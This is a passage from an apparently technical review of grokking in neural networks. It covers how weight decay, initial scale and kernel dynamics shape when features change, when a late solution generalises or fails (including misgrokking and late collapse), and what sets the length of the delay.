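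The student–teacher experiment gives weaker support. A student network learned to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialised teacher, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 0.001 of the teacher's. Changing A shortened or lengthened the delay in accuracy. But Kumar and colleagues show in their appendix that the delay appears at some accuracy thresholds and not at others, while the training and test losses fall together throughout. They call this instance of grokking a mirage. The experiment therefore cannot show that late feature learning causes late generalisation.

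### How features change after the fit

Weight decay keeps the weights changing after the network has fitted its data, but this alone does not explain new features. Kumar and colleagues, citing Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari, suggest that weight decay ends the lazy regime because it changes the kernel at a rate proportional to λ. In Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari's infinite-width limit, however, the kernel only shrinks, without the change of shape that new features require.

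Two theories trace this change to the small training error that weight decay leaves behind. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, analyses a two-layer network with squared loss in three stages. In the lazy stage, the hidden layer stays close to its random initial state while the output layer fits the data. Let F hold the hidden units' outputs and Y the targets, both with their means over the examples subtracted. For a wide network with suitably regular inputs, the signal that the hidden layer then receives from the output layer is proportional to

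λ · YYᵀF

This signal carries information about the targets and vanishes if λ = 0. It also weakens as the network gets wider, which is consistent with features staying fixed in infinitely wide networks.

Each column of the signal depends on only one hidden unit, so in the next stage the units learn independently. A unit with incoming weights w follows the gradient upwards on

E(w) = ½‖Yᵀσ(Xw)‖²

where X contains the inputs and σ is the activation function. E is large when the unit's output correlates strongly with the targets. For modular addition with an odd modulus and a quadratic activation, Tian proves that every local maximum is a wave of a single frequency. In the last stage, the units affect one another, and the signal shifts towards features that the network still lacks.

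Tian tested the sequence on addition modulo 71, using networks with 2,048 hidden units and 40 per cent of the addition table as training data. On average over 15 runs, the output layer changed most at first and the hidden layer later. The networks grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay.

Pracher and colleagues describe the change in terms of the tangent kernel. For a homogeneous network of degree 2, such as a two-layer ReLU network without biases, the kernel evolves as

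dK/dt = −K⁽²⁾r − 2λK

where r is the vector of training errors, f − y, and K⁽²⁾ describes how the kernel changes when the outputs change. The term 2λK shrinks the whole kernel equally, so only the term with r can change its shape.

They then follow a single direction in the space of training outputs. Let y and r now stand for the components of the targets and errors along this direction, and let Λ be the strength of the kernel there. If the direction does not mix with others,

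dΛ/dt ≈ −ar − 2λΛ

The number a measures how much a change in the output along this direction strengthens the kernel there. After the fit, r quickly settles at −2λy/(Λ + 2λ), the error that weight decay leaves behind, as described earlier. Substituting this value gives

dΛ/dt ≈ 2λ(ay/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ)

If a is positive and λ is small, the strength of a direction approaches about √(ay) when y > 0 and decays to zero when y = 0. Both changes take time of order 1/λ, so the kernel gradually concentrates on the directions needed to fit the targets. Pracher and colleagues assume that a is positive and roughly constant rather than deriving this from homogeneity.

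In the four-weight model, the first of these equations is exact with a = 16f, which is about 16 once the data are fitted. Both kernel strengths start at 80,000 and shrink. The strength at (1, 0) therefore approaches √16 = 4, while the strength at (0, 1), where the target is 0, decays to zero. The useful direction grows only relative to the other one.

The error-driven account and Boursier and colleagues' account of movement along the zero-loss set describe the same motion. The remaining error and the norm reduction both come from the balance between weight decay and the loss gradient, so in the limit of small λ there is no clear answer to which of them produces the network's features.

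To observe the change directly, Pracher and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97 and measured its kernel after removing differences in overall scale. Wave-like structure in the kernel strengthened between updates 3,000 and 20,000, and training accuracy was already at its maximum for much of that time. This is better evidence of late feature learning than the length of the delay is, because models with fixed features can also generalise after a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ).

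They also trained 40 pairs of networks, with the same initial weights and data within each pair. For the first 3,000 updates, one network in each pair received a penalty that pulled its kernel towards that of a trained network. On average, the networks with the penalty reached 50 per cent held-out accuracy after about 13,500 updates, compared with 20,200 for the others. The result supports a link between kernel alignment and the delay. But the trained network's kernel also contains information about how the 97 answers relate to one another, so the penalty may have helped by supplying part of the solution. The experiment does not test whether leftover training error caused the alignment in ordinary training.

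### Small initial weights: features before the fit

Tian states that memorisation has to come before feature learning, because the hidden layer receives a useful signal only once the output layer is trained. This does not always hold, because with small initial weights the hidden layer can learn useful directions while the network's output is still close to zero.

Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, prove this for two-layer networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU units, trained by gradient flow without weight decay. Each hidden unit has incoming weights w and an output weight a. While the network's output is near zero, the training errors are nearly constant, and so the units do not influence one another. For ReLU units and squared loss, the incoming weights obey

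dw/dt ≈ a · D(w), where D(w) = (2/n) Σ yₖxₖ

with the sum running over the training examples xₖ that activate the unit. If a is positive, the unit turns towards the sum of these examples weighted by their labels. If a is negative, it turns the opposite way.

A hidden unit changes direction before it grows much, because a weight change comparable to the weights' own small size is enough to turn it. To affect the output, the unit must grow from size α to ordinary size, which takes time proportional to log(1/α). The theorem of Boursier and Flammarion covers an early part of this period. By the end of that part, most units point in one of a few directions or no longer respond to any training example, and all the weights are still small. The theorem requires α to be below a threshold that depends on the data but not on the number of hidden units.

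The two-weight model f = (u² − v²)x shows the reversed order, learning its features before it fits the target. In this example, both weights start at 0.01, the input 1 has target 1, the loss is half the squared error, and there is no weight decay. By time 1, v/u has fallen from 1 to about 0.02, while the output has reached only 0.005. The output reaches 0.99 at about time 3.5. The norm rises from 0.014 to about 1, and training ends near (u, v) = (1, 0.0001), almost exactly at the minimum-norm solution, so reducing the norm later would change almost nothing.

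Early alignment can leave a network unable to fit its training data. Boursier and Flammarion construct a simple dataset on which this happens to a network with small initial weights, however many hidden units it has and however long it trains. Once the units have turned towards a few directions, none may be left to reduce the remaining error. Their theorems do not address delayed generalisation, but they show that training from small weights can skip the period of fixed features. This is consistent with the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, in which the delay disappears at small A.

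Tian's own analysis also allows the hidden layer to receive a signal well before the network fits the data. If the output weights start near zero, a signal proportional to YYᵀF reaches the hidden layer as soon as those weights begin to grow. In Tian's experiments, starting the output weights at exactly zero sped up feature learning, by up to a factor of ten in some deeper networks. The claim that memorisation must come first therefore depends on the hidden layer changing little while the network fits the data.

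### A mixed case: modular addition in three stages

In He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, features begin to form during memorisation and improve afterwards. The study used a two-layer ReLU network with 512 hidden units for addition modulo 23. After training, the weights of each hidden unit follow a wave across the 23 numbers:

weight for number j ≈ c · cos(2πkj/23 + φ)

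Different units have different frequencies k and phases φ, and the network combines them to find the sum.

The choice of frequency resembles early alignment. Each unit starts as a mixture of all the frequencies. When the initial weights are small, the units do not influence one another, and the frequencies within each unit grow at different rates. A frequency grows fastest when it starts with a large amplitude and well-matched phases in the incoming and outgoing weights. He et al. prove, for a quadratic activation and equal initial amplitudes, that the frequency with the best-matched phases comes to dominate with high probability. They analyse the early stage of training and do not prove the three stages of grokking.

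To observe grokking, they trained with AdamW on 75 per cent of the number pairs, using a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 2.

During memorisation, the norm rose rapidly and training accuracy reached 100 per cent. Test accuracy reached about 70 per cent only because the network adds its representations of the two numbers, so it gives the same answer for (i, j) and (j, i). The training set contained a random 75 per cent of the pairs, including the mirror images of about 72 per cent of the held-out pairs. The network failed completely on the rest. Even so, by step 2,200 each unit was already developing a dominant frequency, alongside weaker, unwanted ones.

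In the first generalisation stage, the norm kept rising, but more slowly, while the unwanted frequencies shrank. The test loss fell sharply, and test accuracy approached 100 per cent. He and colleagues attribute the growth of the dominant frequency to the training loss and the removal of the others to weight decay.

The second generalisation stage began at about step 10,000, when the training loss was so small that weight decay dominated. The weight norm fell, and test accuracy slowly approached 100 per cent.

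He and colleagues measured the removal of frequencies by dividing the sum of the fourth powers of a unit's frequency coefficients by the square of the sum of the squared coefficients. This ratio is larger when fewer coefficients dominate and does not change if all the weights shrink by the same factor, so it separates the sharpening of features from a falling norm. However, the separate roles assigned to the loss and weight decay are an interpretation of these curves. They did not test this interpretation, for example by switching off weight decay at the end of memorisation.

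The observed order differs from Tian's, in which the hidden layer barely changes during memorisation. Network width may explain part of the difference, since Tian used four times as many hidden units and his theory predicts weaker feature learning in wider networks. The modulus and the share of the data used for training also differed, so comparing the two experiments cannot isolate the cause. The run by He and colleagues was also far from the limit of small weight decay. At their settings, weight decay alone would shrink the weights by a factor of e in about 5,000 steps, and memorisation took nearly half that time.

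### When each order applies

| Setting | When features change | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|
| Large initial weights and small weight decay (Lyu and colleagues) | After the fit, once the weights are small enough | Falls from the start |
| Large output scale, no weight decay (Kumar and colleagues) | After most of the fall in training loss | Rises |
| Small initial weights, no weight decay (Boursier and Flammarion) | Before the fit | Stays small during alignment |
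| Modular addition with AdamW (He and colleagues) | From memorisation onwards, with sharpening after the fit | Rises, then falls |

A network uses fixed features first and learns new ones later when it can fit its data with only a small relative change in its gradients. Large initial weights make this possible if the initial output is close to zero, and so does a large output scale. The network then learns new features only if weight decay keeps the weights moving or the kernel solution leaves some training error to correct. This order delays generalisation only if the initial features are poor for the task and the new ones are better.

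"Features first, norm later" compares a different pair of events, the change in features and the fall in norm. This order holds in the modular-addition run of He and colleagues, where the useful frequencies emerged and most of the unwanted ones disappeared before the norm began to fall. It does not hold in the theorems of Lyu and colleagues, where most of the fall in norm comes before any substantial change in features. In the polynomial experiment of Kumar and colleagues, features change without any later fall in norm.

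A network can also follow both descriptions if it first fits its data with fixed features, then learns new ones while its norm rises, and loses norm only at the end. In He and colleagues' run, test accuracy was already close to 100 per cent when the norm began to fall, so the falling norm cannot explain most of the improvement. Weight decay may still have caused the improvement by removing unwanted frequencies while the total norm was rising.

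## When the late solution generalises and when it does not

A network generalises after a delay only if its early solution suits the task badly and its late solution suits it well. If the early solution suits the task better than the late one, the same training procedure makes test performance worse. If both suit the task, the network generalises without a delay, and if neither does, it never generalises.

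### From the L2 margin to the L1 margin

Lyu and colleagues work out both solutions for the diagonal linear network. With d inputs it computes

f = Σₖ (uₖ² − vₖ²)xₖ

which is a linear function of the input with coefficients βₖ = uₖ² − vₖ². The margin of a linear classifier depends on how one measures the size of β. The L2 margin is the smallest value of yᵢ(β · xᵢ) on the training set after rescaling β to Euclidean length 1. The L1 margin is the same quantity after rescaling β so that Σₖ|βₖ| = 1.

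The early phase maximises the L2 margin. All weights start equal, and at that point the gradient features of an input x are (2x, −2x). The shortest displacement h of the weights that produces given coefficients β changes u and v by equal and opposite amounts, and its squared length is ‖β‖²/8. Minimising the length of h therefore minimises the length of β, so the kernel predictor is the linear classifier with the largest L2 margin.

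The late phase penalises coefficients differently from the early phase. The squared weight norm uₖ² + vₖ² needed to produce βₖ as a difference of two squares is smallest when one of the weights is zero, and it then equals |βₖ|. The smallest squared weight norm for given coefficients is therefore Σₖ|βₖ|, so the global optimum of the late problem is the classifier with the largest L1 margin. The general theorem guarantees only a KKT point, but Lyu and colleagues expect that one could prove global optimality for this network.

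For regression, a short calculation supplies that proof. Let gₖ be the derivative of the training loss with respect to βₖ. Gradient flow with weight decay gives

duₖ/dt = −2gₖuₖ − λuₖ
dvₖ/dt = +2gₖvₖ − λvₖ

As in the two-weight model, the product uₖvₖ equals ε = α²e^(−2λt), here for every k, while log(uₖ/vₖ) changes at the rate −4gₖ. The vector g is a linear combination of the training inputs, so log(uₖ/vₖ) = Σᵢ cᵢxᵢₖ for some numbers cᵢ. In terms of β this reads

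arcsinh(βₖ/(2ε)) = Σᵢ cᵢxᵢₖ

which is the first-order condition for minimising Σₖ q(βₖ) among all coefficients with the same training outputs, where q is the function with slope arcsinh(z/(2ε)). Because q is convex, satisfying the condition is enough for a global minimum. For coefficients much smaller than ε, q is nearly z²/(4ε), an L2 penalty. For coefficients much larger than ε, it is nearly proportional to |z|, an L1 penalty. Weight decay shrinks ε over time and so turns the first penalty into the second. If training continues to time (1 + c)(log α)/λ, the coefficients approach an interpolating solution with the smallest Σₖ|βₖ| as α grows.

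Whether this change helps depends on the true rule. For two inputs and a single training example, x = (1, 2) with target 1, the early solution is β = (0.2, 0.4) and the late one is β = (0, 0.5). The table gives each solution's expected squared test error on independent standard normal inputs for four possible true rules, all of which fit the training example.

| True coefficients | Early test error | Late test error |
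|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5) | 0.05 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0 | 0.05 |
| (0.1, 0.45) | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| (1, 0) | 0.80 | 1.25 |

The weights follow the same path in all four cases. In the last case, the true rule uses only one input, yet the late solution does worse than the early one. This is because minimising Σₖ|βₖ| favours the larger input, which the true rule does not use. A preference for sparse coefficients recovers a sparse rule only when there are enough examples to exclude the wrong sparse rules.

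### A sparse rule in 100,000 dimensions

Lyu and colleagues tested the favourable case with inputs whose d coordinates are random signs, +1 or −1. The label is the sign of a sum of k coordinates, each multiplied by a fixed random sign. They used d = 100,000 and k = 3.

Standard generalisation bounds suggest that, ignoring constants, the L2 classifier needs on the order of kd examples (300,000 here) and the L1 classifier on the order of k² log d (about 100). The experiment used 256 examples, with a weight decay of 0.001 and an initial weight norm of 128. The network soon fitted the training set but failed on test data. Its test accuracy later rose sharply to 100 per cent.

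The two sample sizes come from upper bounds on the error, so they do not prove that, with 256 examples, the L2 classifier fails or the L1 classifier succeeds. With the constants in Lyu and colleagues' appendix, the L1 bound on the error rate is above 3 at 256 examples and falls below 1 only at about 4,000.

A direct estimate explains the early failure better. In 100,000 dimensions, 256 random inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the L2 classifier is close to the sum of the training inputs multiplied by their labels. Each of the three relevant coordinates agrees with the label three times out of four, so its coefficient in this sum is about 128. Each irrelevant coordinate has a coefficient of about 16 with a random sign. On a new input, the relevant coordinates contribute 128 or 384 to the score, while the 99,997 irrelevant ones add noise of about 5,000. Test accuracy should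 therefore be about 51.5 per cent. But on a training input, the input's own term adds 100,000 to the score, which outweighs the noise.

Training in this run starts in the kernel regime, although the initialisation looks small. If the weights started equal, as in the theory, a norm of 128 over 200,000 weights would make each weight 0.29. The early classifier is also spread over 100,000 coefficients, each of the order of 0.001. These are far below 2ε, which starts at 0.16, so the penalty q is still nearly quadratic.

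### Misgrokking

Lyu and colleagues also constructed data on which the early classifier generalises better than the late one. They drew inputs from a normal distribution, chose a random direction β* of length 1, and labelled each input by its side of the boundary perpendicular to β*. They then moved the two classes apart along β* to leave a gap of 25. Training on 32 examples first gave 100 per cent test accuracy, but after much longer training accuracy fell to nearly 50 per cent, which they call misgrokking.

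A random direction spreads its length over all coordinates, so no single coordinate carries much of the signal. Suppose d is again 100,000. The early classifier adds up all the coordinates, and its cosine with β* is only about 0.23. The gap between the classes is so wide that the classifier is still about 99.9 per cent accurate.

The late classifier has to keep Σₖ|βₖ| small, but β* is so spread out that its absolute coefficients sum to about 250. Its L1 margin is therefore only about 12.5/250 = 0.05. With 100,000 coordinates and only 32 training examples, a few coordinates will match the labels by chance. A rough calculation gives the best classifier built from such coordinates an L1 margin of about 0.7. The late phase therefore replaces a classifier that uses the real signal with one that relies mostly on coincidences, although both classify the training set perfectly.

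This run and the sparse one use the same kind of training procedure. In both, large initial weights and small weight decay lead from the L2-margin solution to the L1-margin solution, and the data determine whether the later solution generalises better.

### Sparsity, noise and the last stretch before an exact fit

Kur and colleagues measure how much a match between penalty and target matters. They study linear regression with many features, penalising coefficients by the size measure

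(Σₖ|βₖ|^r)^(1/r)

which gives the L1 norm for r = 1 and the L2 norm for r = 2. As they weaken the penalty, the training error falls and reaches zero at a critical strength. They calculate how much the test error changes for each unit of training error removed just before that point. If this ratio is positive, fitting the data exactly is better than fitting them almost exactly.

| Penalty | Target and labels | Test error as the fit becomes exact |
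|---|---|---|
| L1 | Sparse, no noise, number of examples at a critical value | Falls infinitely faster than training error |
| Strictly between L1 and L2 | Sparse enough, far more features than examples, with or without noise | Falls |
| L1 | Noisy labels | Rises |
| L2 | No noise | Does not change to first order |
| L2 | Noisy labels | Rises |
| L1, or between L1 and L2 | Normally distributed coefficients, no sparsity | Rises |

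The critical number of examples in the first row is the known minimum for recovering a sparse target by L1 minimisation. In the second row, the gain grows as the penalty moves towards L1 and as the target becomes sparser. The last row is the regression counterpart of misgrokking, because the penalty favours sparse solutions but the target is not sparse.

*To Grok Grokking* proves that ridge regression can generalise late. The delay is caused by a part of the initial weights that decays slowly. The entry for L2 without noise is consistent with this proof because it compares finished solutions, which leaves out that part of the weights.

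Kur and colleagues also trained diagonal linear networks by plain gradient descent on 2,000 examples with 10,000 features. The late improvement was larger for smaller initial weights and sparser targets. The first result seems to conflict with the two-phase account, in which large initial weights cause the delay, but these networks were trained without weight decay. Without it, the initial scale fixes the penalty throughout training, close to L1 for small initial weights and close to L2 for large ones. With weight decay, ε shrinks whatever its initial value, so a network with large initial weights also reaches the L1-like penalty, but later. Kur and colleagues plot test error against training error, so their curves show a large gain near an exact fit even where the gain did not take long.

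They found the same ordering in transformers trained on modular arithmetic, where the gain near an exact fit shrank as the output scale increased. This agrees only qualitatively with the theory, because nobody has identified the representation in which modular arithmetic would be a sparse regression problem for a transformer.

### Filling in a matrix

In matrix completion, eigenvalues replace coefficients and low rank replaces sparsity. When U and V in the model W = UUᵀ − VVᵀ start at a multiple of the identity matrix, the output for entry (i, j) at first responds only to the weights Uᵢⱼ, Uⱼᵢ, Vᵢⱼ and Vⱼᵢ. Entries that are not mirror images of each other share none of these weights, so the kernel between them is zero and the early solution leaves unobserved entries at 0.

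The late solution couples the entries through the weight norm. For a given W, the smallest value of ‖U‖² + ‖V‖² is the nuclear norm of W, which for a symmetric matrix is the sum of the absolute values of its eigenvalues. Consider a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, t), where t is unobserved. Its nuclear norm is √((t − 1)² + 4) for t up to 1, and 1 + t above that. The norm is smallest at t = 1, where the matrix has rank 1. The kernel solution gives t = 0 and a matrix of rank 2.

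With so few entries, a low nuclear norm does not always mean low rank. The multiplication table for the numbers 1 and 2 has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) and also has rank 1. If the last entry is missing and t is the value filled in, the nuclear norm is √((t − 1)² + 16) for t up to 4 and larger for t above 4. It is smallest at t = 1, where the matrix has rank 2. The late solution therefore fills in 1 for 2 × 2, which is wrong, though closer to 4 than the early solution's 0.

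Lyu and colleagues tried a larger multiplication table, a 97 × 97 matrix whose (i, j) entry is ij/97² for i and j from 0 to 96. They trained the model on a random 5 per cent of the entries, about 470. The initial scale was α = 10, the weight decay 0.0001 and the learning rate 0.1. The model fitted the observed entries in about ten steps, but the test loss stayed high until it dropped sharply after about a million steps. Filling the unobserved entries with zeros gives a mean squared error of about 0.11, the average of the squared entries.

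The switching-time formula, (log α)/λ, predicts a transition at about 230,000 steps, but the observed transition came roughly four times as late. The formula leaves out a constant multiple of 1/λ. Since 1/λ is 100,000 steps here, that missing term can easily account for the difference.

The recovery theorem does not explain why 470 entries were enough. It requires at least on the order of μ⁴d log² d observations, where μ measures how unevenly the content of the matrix is spread over its rows. For this table μ is about 3, so the expression comes to roughly 160,000, but the table has only 9,409 entries. Unless the unstated constant is very small, the theorem does not apply here. The experiment supports the preference for low rank at a sample size well below what the proof covers. The rank-3 experiment of Boursier and colleagues was a far easier recovery problem, since it used half the entries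 of a smaller matrix.

### Modular addition

Sparse classification and matrix completion were chosen to suit the theory. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the same test to modular addition, where the effect was first found. The network has one hidden layer, no biases, and an activation that squares its input. The paper analyses two versions of the task for a modulus p. In the regression version, the network receives one of p³ triples (a, b, c) and should output p if a + b ≡ c and 0 otherwise. In the classification version, it receives one of p² pairs (a, b) and has to choose c.

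The argument about the early phase uses a symmetry. Because the numbers are only arbitrary symbols and the initial weights are random and independent, relabelling the symbols does not change how well the network learns on average. For a kernel method with the same symmetry, the true addition table must be exactly as hard to learn as any table obtained from it by permuting the labels. But the kernel is fixed before training, and with n examples the method's predictions are combinations of only n functions. Combinations of so few functions cannot approximate all the permuted tables at once.

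Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that, for some constant C, any such kernel method trained on fewer than Cp³ triples has an expected squared error at least half that of a predictor that always outputs zero. For classification, the corresponding threshold is Cp² pairs. They also prove that the kernel predictor of a sufficiently wide network fits its training data exactly. Any network still in the kernel regime therefore shows the early phase of grokking, an exact fit with a large test error.

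The lower bound applies to squared error, not accuracy. A classifier can have a large squared error and still give the right answer the highest score every time. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture a bound on accuracy but do not prove it. The lower bound also has no numerical value for C, so it is unknown whether the shares of the table used for training in the runs described earlier, 40 and 50 per cent, fall below C.

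For the late phase, Mohamadi and colleagues prove that any network that fits the training triples exactly generalises if its largest weight is small. More precisely, the absolute value of the largest weight, which is the L∞ norm, must be within a constant factor of the smallest value possible for an exact fit. The test error relative to the zero predictor is then at most of order

(p²/n) · log³ n

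plus a smaller term. For large p, this requires only slightly more than p² of the p³ triples, a share that tends to zero, whereas a kernel method needs a constant share. In the classification version, about p^(5/3) of the p² pairs suffice, up to logarithmic factors, if the network also reaches a margin of at least p on them. For p = 97 that is about 2,050 of 9,409 pairs, or 22 per cent.

The difference between early and late solutions is clear only for large p. For p = 97, log³ n is about 2,600 when n is the total number of triples. This is larger than p, so the regression bound is uninformative unless its hidden constant is small.

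A more basic difficulty is that weight decay under gradient flow reduces the Euclidean norm, whereas the guarantee concerns the largest single weight, and reducing one can increase the other. This network's output has degree 3 in its weights, so replacing a hidden unit with eight copies and halving all their weights leaves the output unchanged, because 8 × (1/2)³ = 1. The largest weight halves, but the unit's contribution to the squared Euclidean norm doubles, because 8 × (1/2)² = 2. Reducing the Euclidean norm therefore favours concentrating the computation in few units, even though spreading it over many would make the largest weight smaller.

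Mohamadi and colleagues chose the L∞ norm partly because earlier work showed that full-batch AdamW with weight decay can converge only to KKT points of a problem with a limit on the largest weight. Their guarantee may therefore be closer to the way people usually train transformers than to the gradient flow of Lyu and colleagues. Both proofs remain incomplete because no theorem shows that the Euclidean late solution generalises on modular addition, or that training reaches a solution with a near-minimal L∞ norm.

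The evidence for the last step is experimental. Mohamadi and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent with a tiny L∞ penalty, for several values of p up to 433. The networks generalised, and their largest weights did not grow with p. Without the penalty, a few weights did grow with p, but Mohamadi and colleagues consider them unimportant to the network's behaviour.

They also measured the tangent kernel during training, in these networks and in a one-layer transformer trained with AdamW. It barely changed until the network had fitted its training data, then changed greatly. The small early change is good evidence that memorisation took place in the kernel regime. The large later change is weaker evidence that the network learned new features, because they measured the plain difference between two kernels, which is also affected by a change of scale alone.

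### Late collapse after grokking

Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, continued a known grokking experiment to ten million steps on the same dataset. Test accuracy rose and later fell, while training accuracy remained perfect. They call the fall anti-grokking, and distinguish it from "ungrokking", in which a network that has grokked loses its ability to generalise when trained further on a smaller dataset.

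The network had three layers, with 200 units in each hidden layer, and learned to recognise handwritten digits from 1,000 MNIST images. Its initial weights were eight times the usual size. Training used AdamW with no weight decay and a squared-error loss. Test accuracy began to rise quickly after about 100,000 steps, peaked at about a million, and had fallen to about 50 per cent by ten million. In a comparison run with a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy fell slightly from its peak and then levelled off.

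Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, added a transformer trained on modular addition and reported the same sequence. They describe test accuracy in both models as collapsing to chance. This overstates the drop for the digits, where accuracy remained above the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten digits.

*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) treats the collapse as ordinary overfitting and links it to what it calls correlation traps. To find these, it shuffles the entries of a layer's weight matrix at random and looks for eigenvalues far above the range that random matrix theory predicts. Shuffling destroys any pattern in the arrangement of the weights, so any outlier that remains must come from the values themselves, for instance from a few extremely large weights. In the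 digit network without weight decay, the first layer had no traps after 100,000 or a million steps and an average of 7.5 after ten million. The paper proposes using these traps to detect overfitting without training or test data.

The traps accompany the collapse but do not explain it by themselves. The run with weight decay also developed traps, two in the first layer and one in the second, but its accuracy hardly fell. The number or size of the traps may matter more than their presence.

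The collapse of the digit network is not misgrokking as Lyu and colleagues define it. In misgrokking, test accuracy is high from the early phase and falls once, when small weight decay moves the weights to a low-norm or large-margin solution. The digit network had no weight decay, and its weight norm was still rising during the collapse. Adding weight decay, which causes misgrokking, made the collapse milder. The digit network had also already changed from a poor solution to a good one before it declined. A theory with one early and one late solution accounts for only one such change.

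It is unclear what moves the weights so late in the digit network. Gradient flow would stop at an exact fit here, but AdamW does not have to. It divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so the weights can keep moving quickly even when the gradients are tiny. This may contribute to the collapse. The comparison with and without weight decay does not test this possibility, but repeating the run with plain gradient descent would.

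It is less certain when the late solution generalises in transformers trained with weight decay. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) trained small transformers on addition modulo 97 for 20,000 passes through the data, with five random seeds for each strength of weight decay.

| Weight decay | Runs that kept their generalisation |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 of 5 |
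| 1.0 | 3 of 5 |
| 2.0 | 4 of 5 |

Five runs per setting are too few to show a trend. But if the low-norm solution to modular addition generalised badly, most of the runs should have declined, especially those with strong weight decay, which reach the late phase soonest. Sixteen of the twenty did not, so a mismatch between the late solution and the task is unlikely to explain the four failures. These four runs may have reached a different KKT point, since the seed determined both the initial weights and the choice of training examples. Verma also found that heavy-tailed structure in the weight matrices formed when the networks began to generalise and not during the later decline, whereas Prakash and Martin report different timing, so the late declines in the two sets of experiments may have different causes.

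## What sets the length of the delay

Each step of gradient descent with weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate, and adds the change that the data cause. The training loss preserves whatever the network needs to fit its data, and the rest shrinks at this rate. Suppose the part that the fit does not need starts with size A, and the network generalises once that part has shrunk to size B. The delay is then about

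log(A/B)/(ηλ) steps,

or log(A/B)/λ in gradient flow time. On a curved zero-loss set, the loss gradient resists some of the shrinkage, so the delay can be longer than this.

The predicted timescales differ mainly in the choice of A and B. Boursier and colleagues keep the initial weights fixed while λ goes to zero, so log(A/B) is constant and the delay is proportional to 1/λ. Lyu and colleagues start from weights of size α that have to shrink to ordinary size, which gives (log α)/λ. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, compare the norm at memorisation with the norm after generalisation. Their predicted delay is 1/(ηλ) times the logarithm of a norm ratio, and it includes η because they measure the delay in steps.

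### Initial scale and weight decay in modular addition

Lyu and colleagues varied α and λ in the modular-addition experiment described at the start of the report, using a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units.

In the first sweep, they multiplied a standard random initialisation by a factor α between 1 and 100 and set the second layer to zero. The larger α was, the later test accuracy jumped. According to the formula, going from α = 1 to α = 100 should lengthen the delay by about 23 million steps at their standard settings, more than twice the length of the original run.

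In the second sweep, stronger weight decay made the jump happen earlier. Above a fairly small value of λ, however, weight decay interfered with the fit, and training accuracy eventually collapsed.

The two-weight model f = (u² − v²)x shows how this collapse can happen. With the loss (f − 1)² and the single input x = 1, a small weight u grows at the rate 4 − λ. The model settles at an output of 1 − λ/4 if λ is below 4, but both weights and the output shrink to zero if λ is above 4. In that case, a model with large initial weights still fits the example at first, because the loss gradient is then much stronger than the decay, and it loses the fit only when its weights have become small.

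These sweeps are good evidence for the direction of both effects, since plain full-batch gradient descent leaves few other explanations. They are weaker evidence for the formula (log α)/λ, which requires the delay to grow by the same amount for every tenfold increase in α and omits a constant that matters at ordinary values of α.

### Ridge regression: a delay with known bounds

*To Grok Grokking* bounds the delay at finite values of the training settings, for a linear model on fixed features. In the simplest case, the target is zero everywhere, so the model only has to unlearn its random initial weights. Each training step multiplies the weight component along a given direction by 1 − η(h + λ), where h is how strongly that direction affects the training outputs. Directions that leave all the training outputs unchanged have h = 0, so their components shrink more slowly, by a factor of 1 −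 ηλ per step. With m features and n examples, there are at least m − n of these slow directions.

Let E be the initial training error and R the part of the initial test error that comes from the slow directions. A short calculation gives the approximate times at which the training error falls below ε and the test error falls below c:

t₁ ≤ log(E/ε)/(2ηh), where h is the smallest non-zero strength

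t₂ = log(R/c)/(2ηλ)

The factor of 2 appears because the errors are squared. For η = 0.1, λ = 0.0001, h = 0.1 and E = R = 1, the training error reaches 0.01 within about 230 steps, but the test error takes about 230,000.

The initial weights come from a normal distribution, and R is proportional to its variance. Making the initial weights ten times as large therefore multiplies R by 100, which adds another 230,000 steps in this example. If the weights start at zero, R is zero and there is no delay.

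For targets other than zero, the proof combines an upper bound on the training error that falls quickly with a lower bound on the test error that falls more slowly. In the paper's experiments with two-layer ReLU networks, the delay depended on the training settings in qualitatively the same way. The proof does not extend to those networks, whose slow directions change during training.

### Which directions matter, and the effect of momentum

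*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) makes the linear analysis more precise by separating the slow directions that change predictions on new inputs from those that change no predictions. Only the first kind can delay generalisation, and Kim calls the space they span the grokking subspace.

In Musat's two-weight addition model, for example, this subspace is the line along which w₁ + w₂ stays constant. Suppose the model had a third weight whose input is always zero. This weight would shrink just as slowly and add to the norm, but never affect the test error. The total norm can therefore be a misleading measure of how close a network is to generalising.

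Kim also includes momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. Let q_k be the position along a slow direction after k steps, measured from its final value. It obeys

q_{k+1} = (1 + β − ηλ)q_k − βq_{k−1}

For small ηλ, the slow part of the solution shrinks by a factor of about 1 − ηλ/(1 − β) per step. The number of steps needed to bring q from its initial size down to ε is then approximately

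((1 − β)/(ηλ)) · log(|q₀|/ε)

With the common momentum coefficient β = 0.9, the delay is a tenth as long as it would be without momentum, because a steady pull towards zero accumulates over successive steps.

This speed-up depends on how the software applies weight decay. Momentum accumulates the decay only if it is part of the gradient. When the decay acts directly on the weights, as in AdamW, the delay in Kim's model stays at 1/(ηλ) times the logarithm. Two training runs with the same η and λ, both with β = 0.9, can therefore have delays that differ tenfold.

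The recurrence is exact only for models that are linear in their parameters, with squared loss and full-batch training. In a synthetic model of this type, Kim confirmed the predictions without fitting any constants. In one test, Kim rescaled the component in the grokking subspace without changing any training prediction, and the delay shifted by the logarithm of the scaling factor, as predicted.

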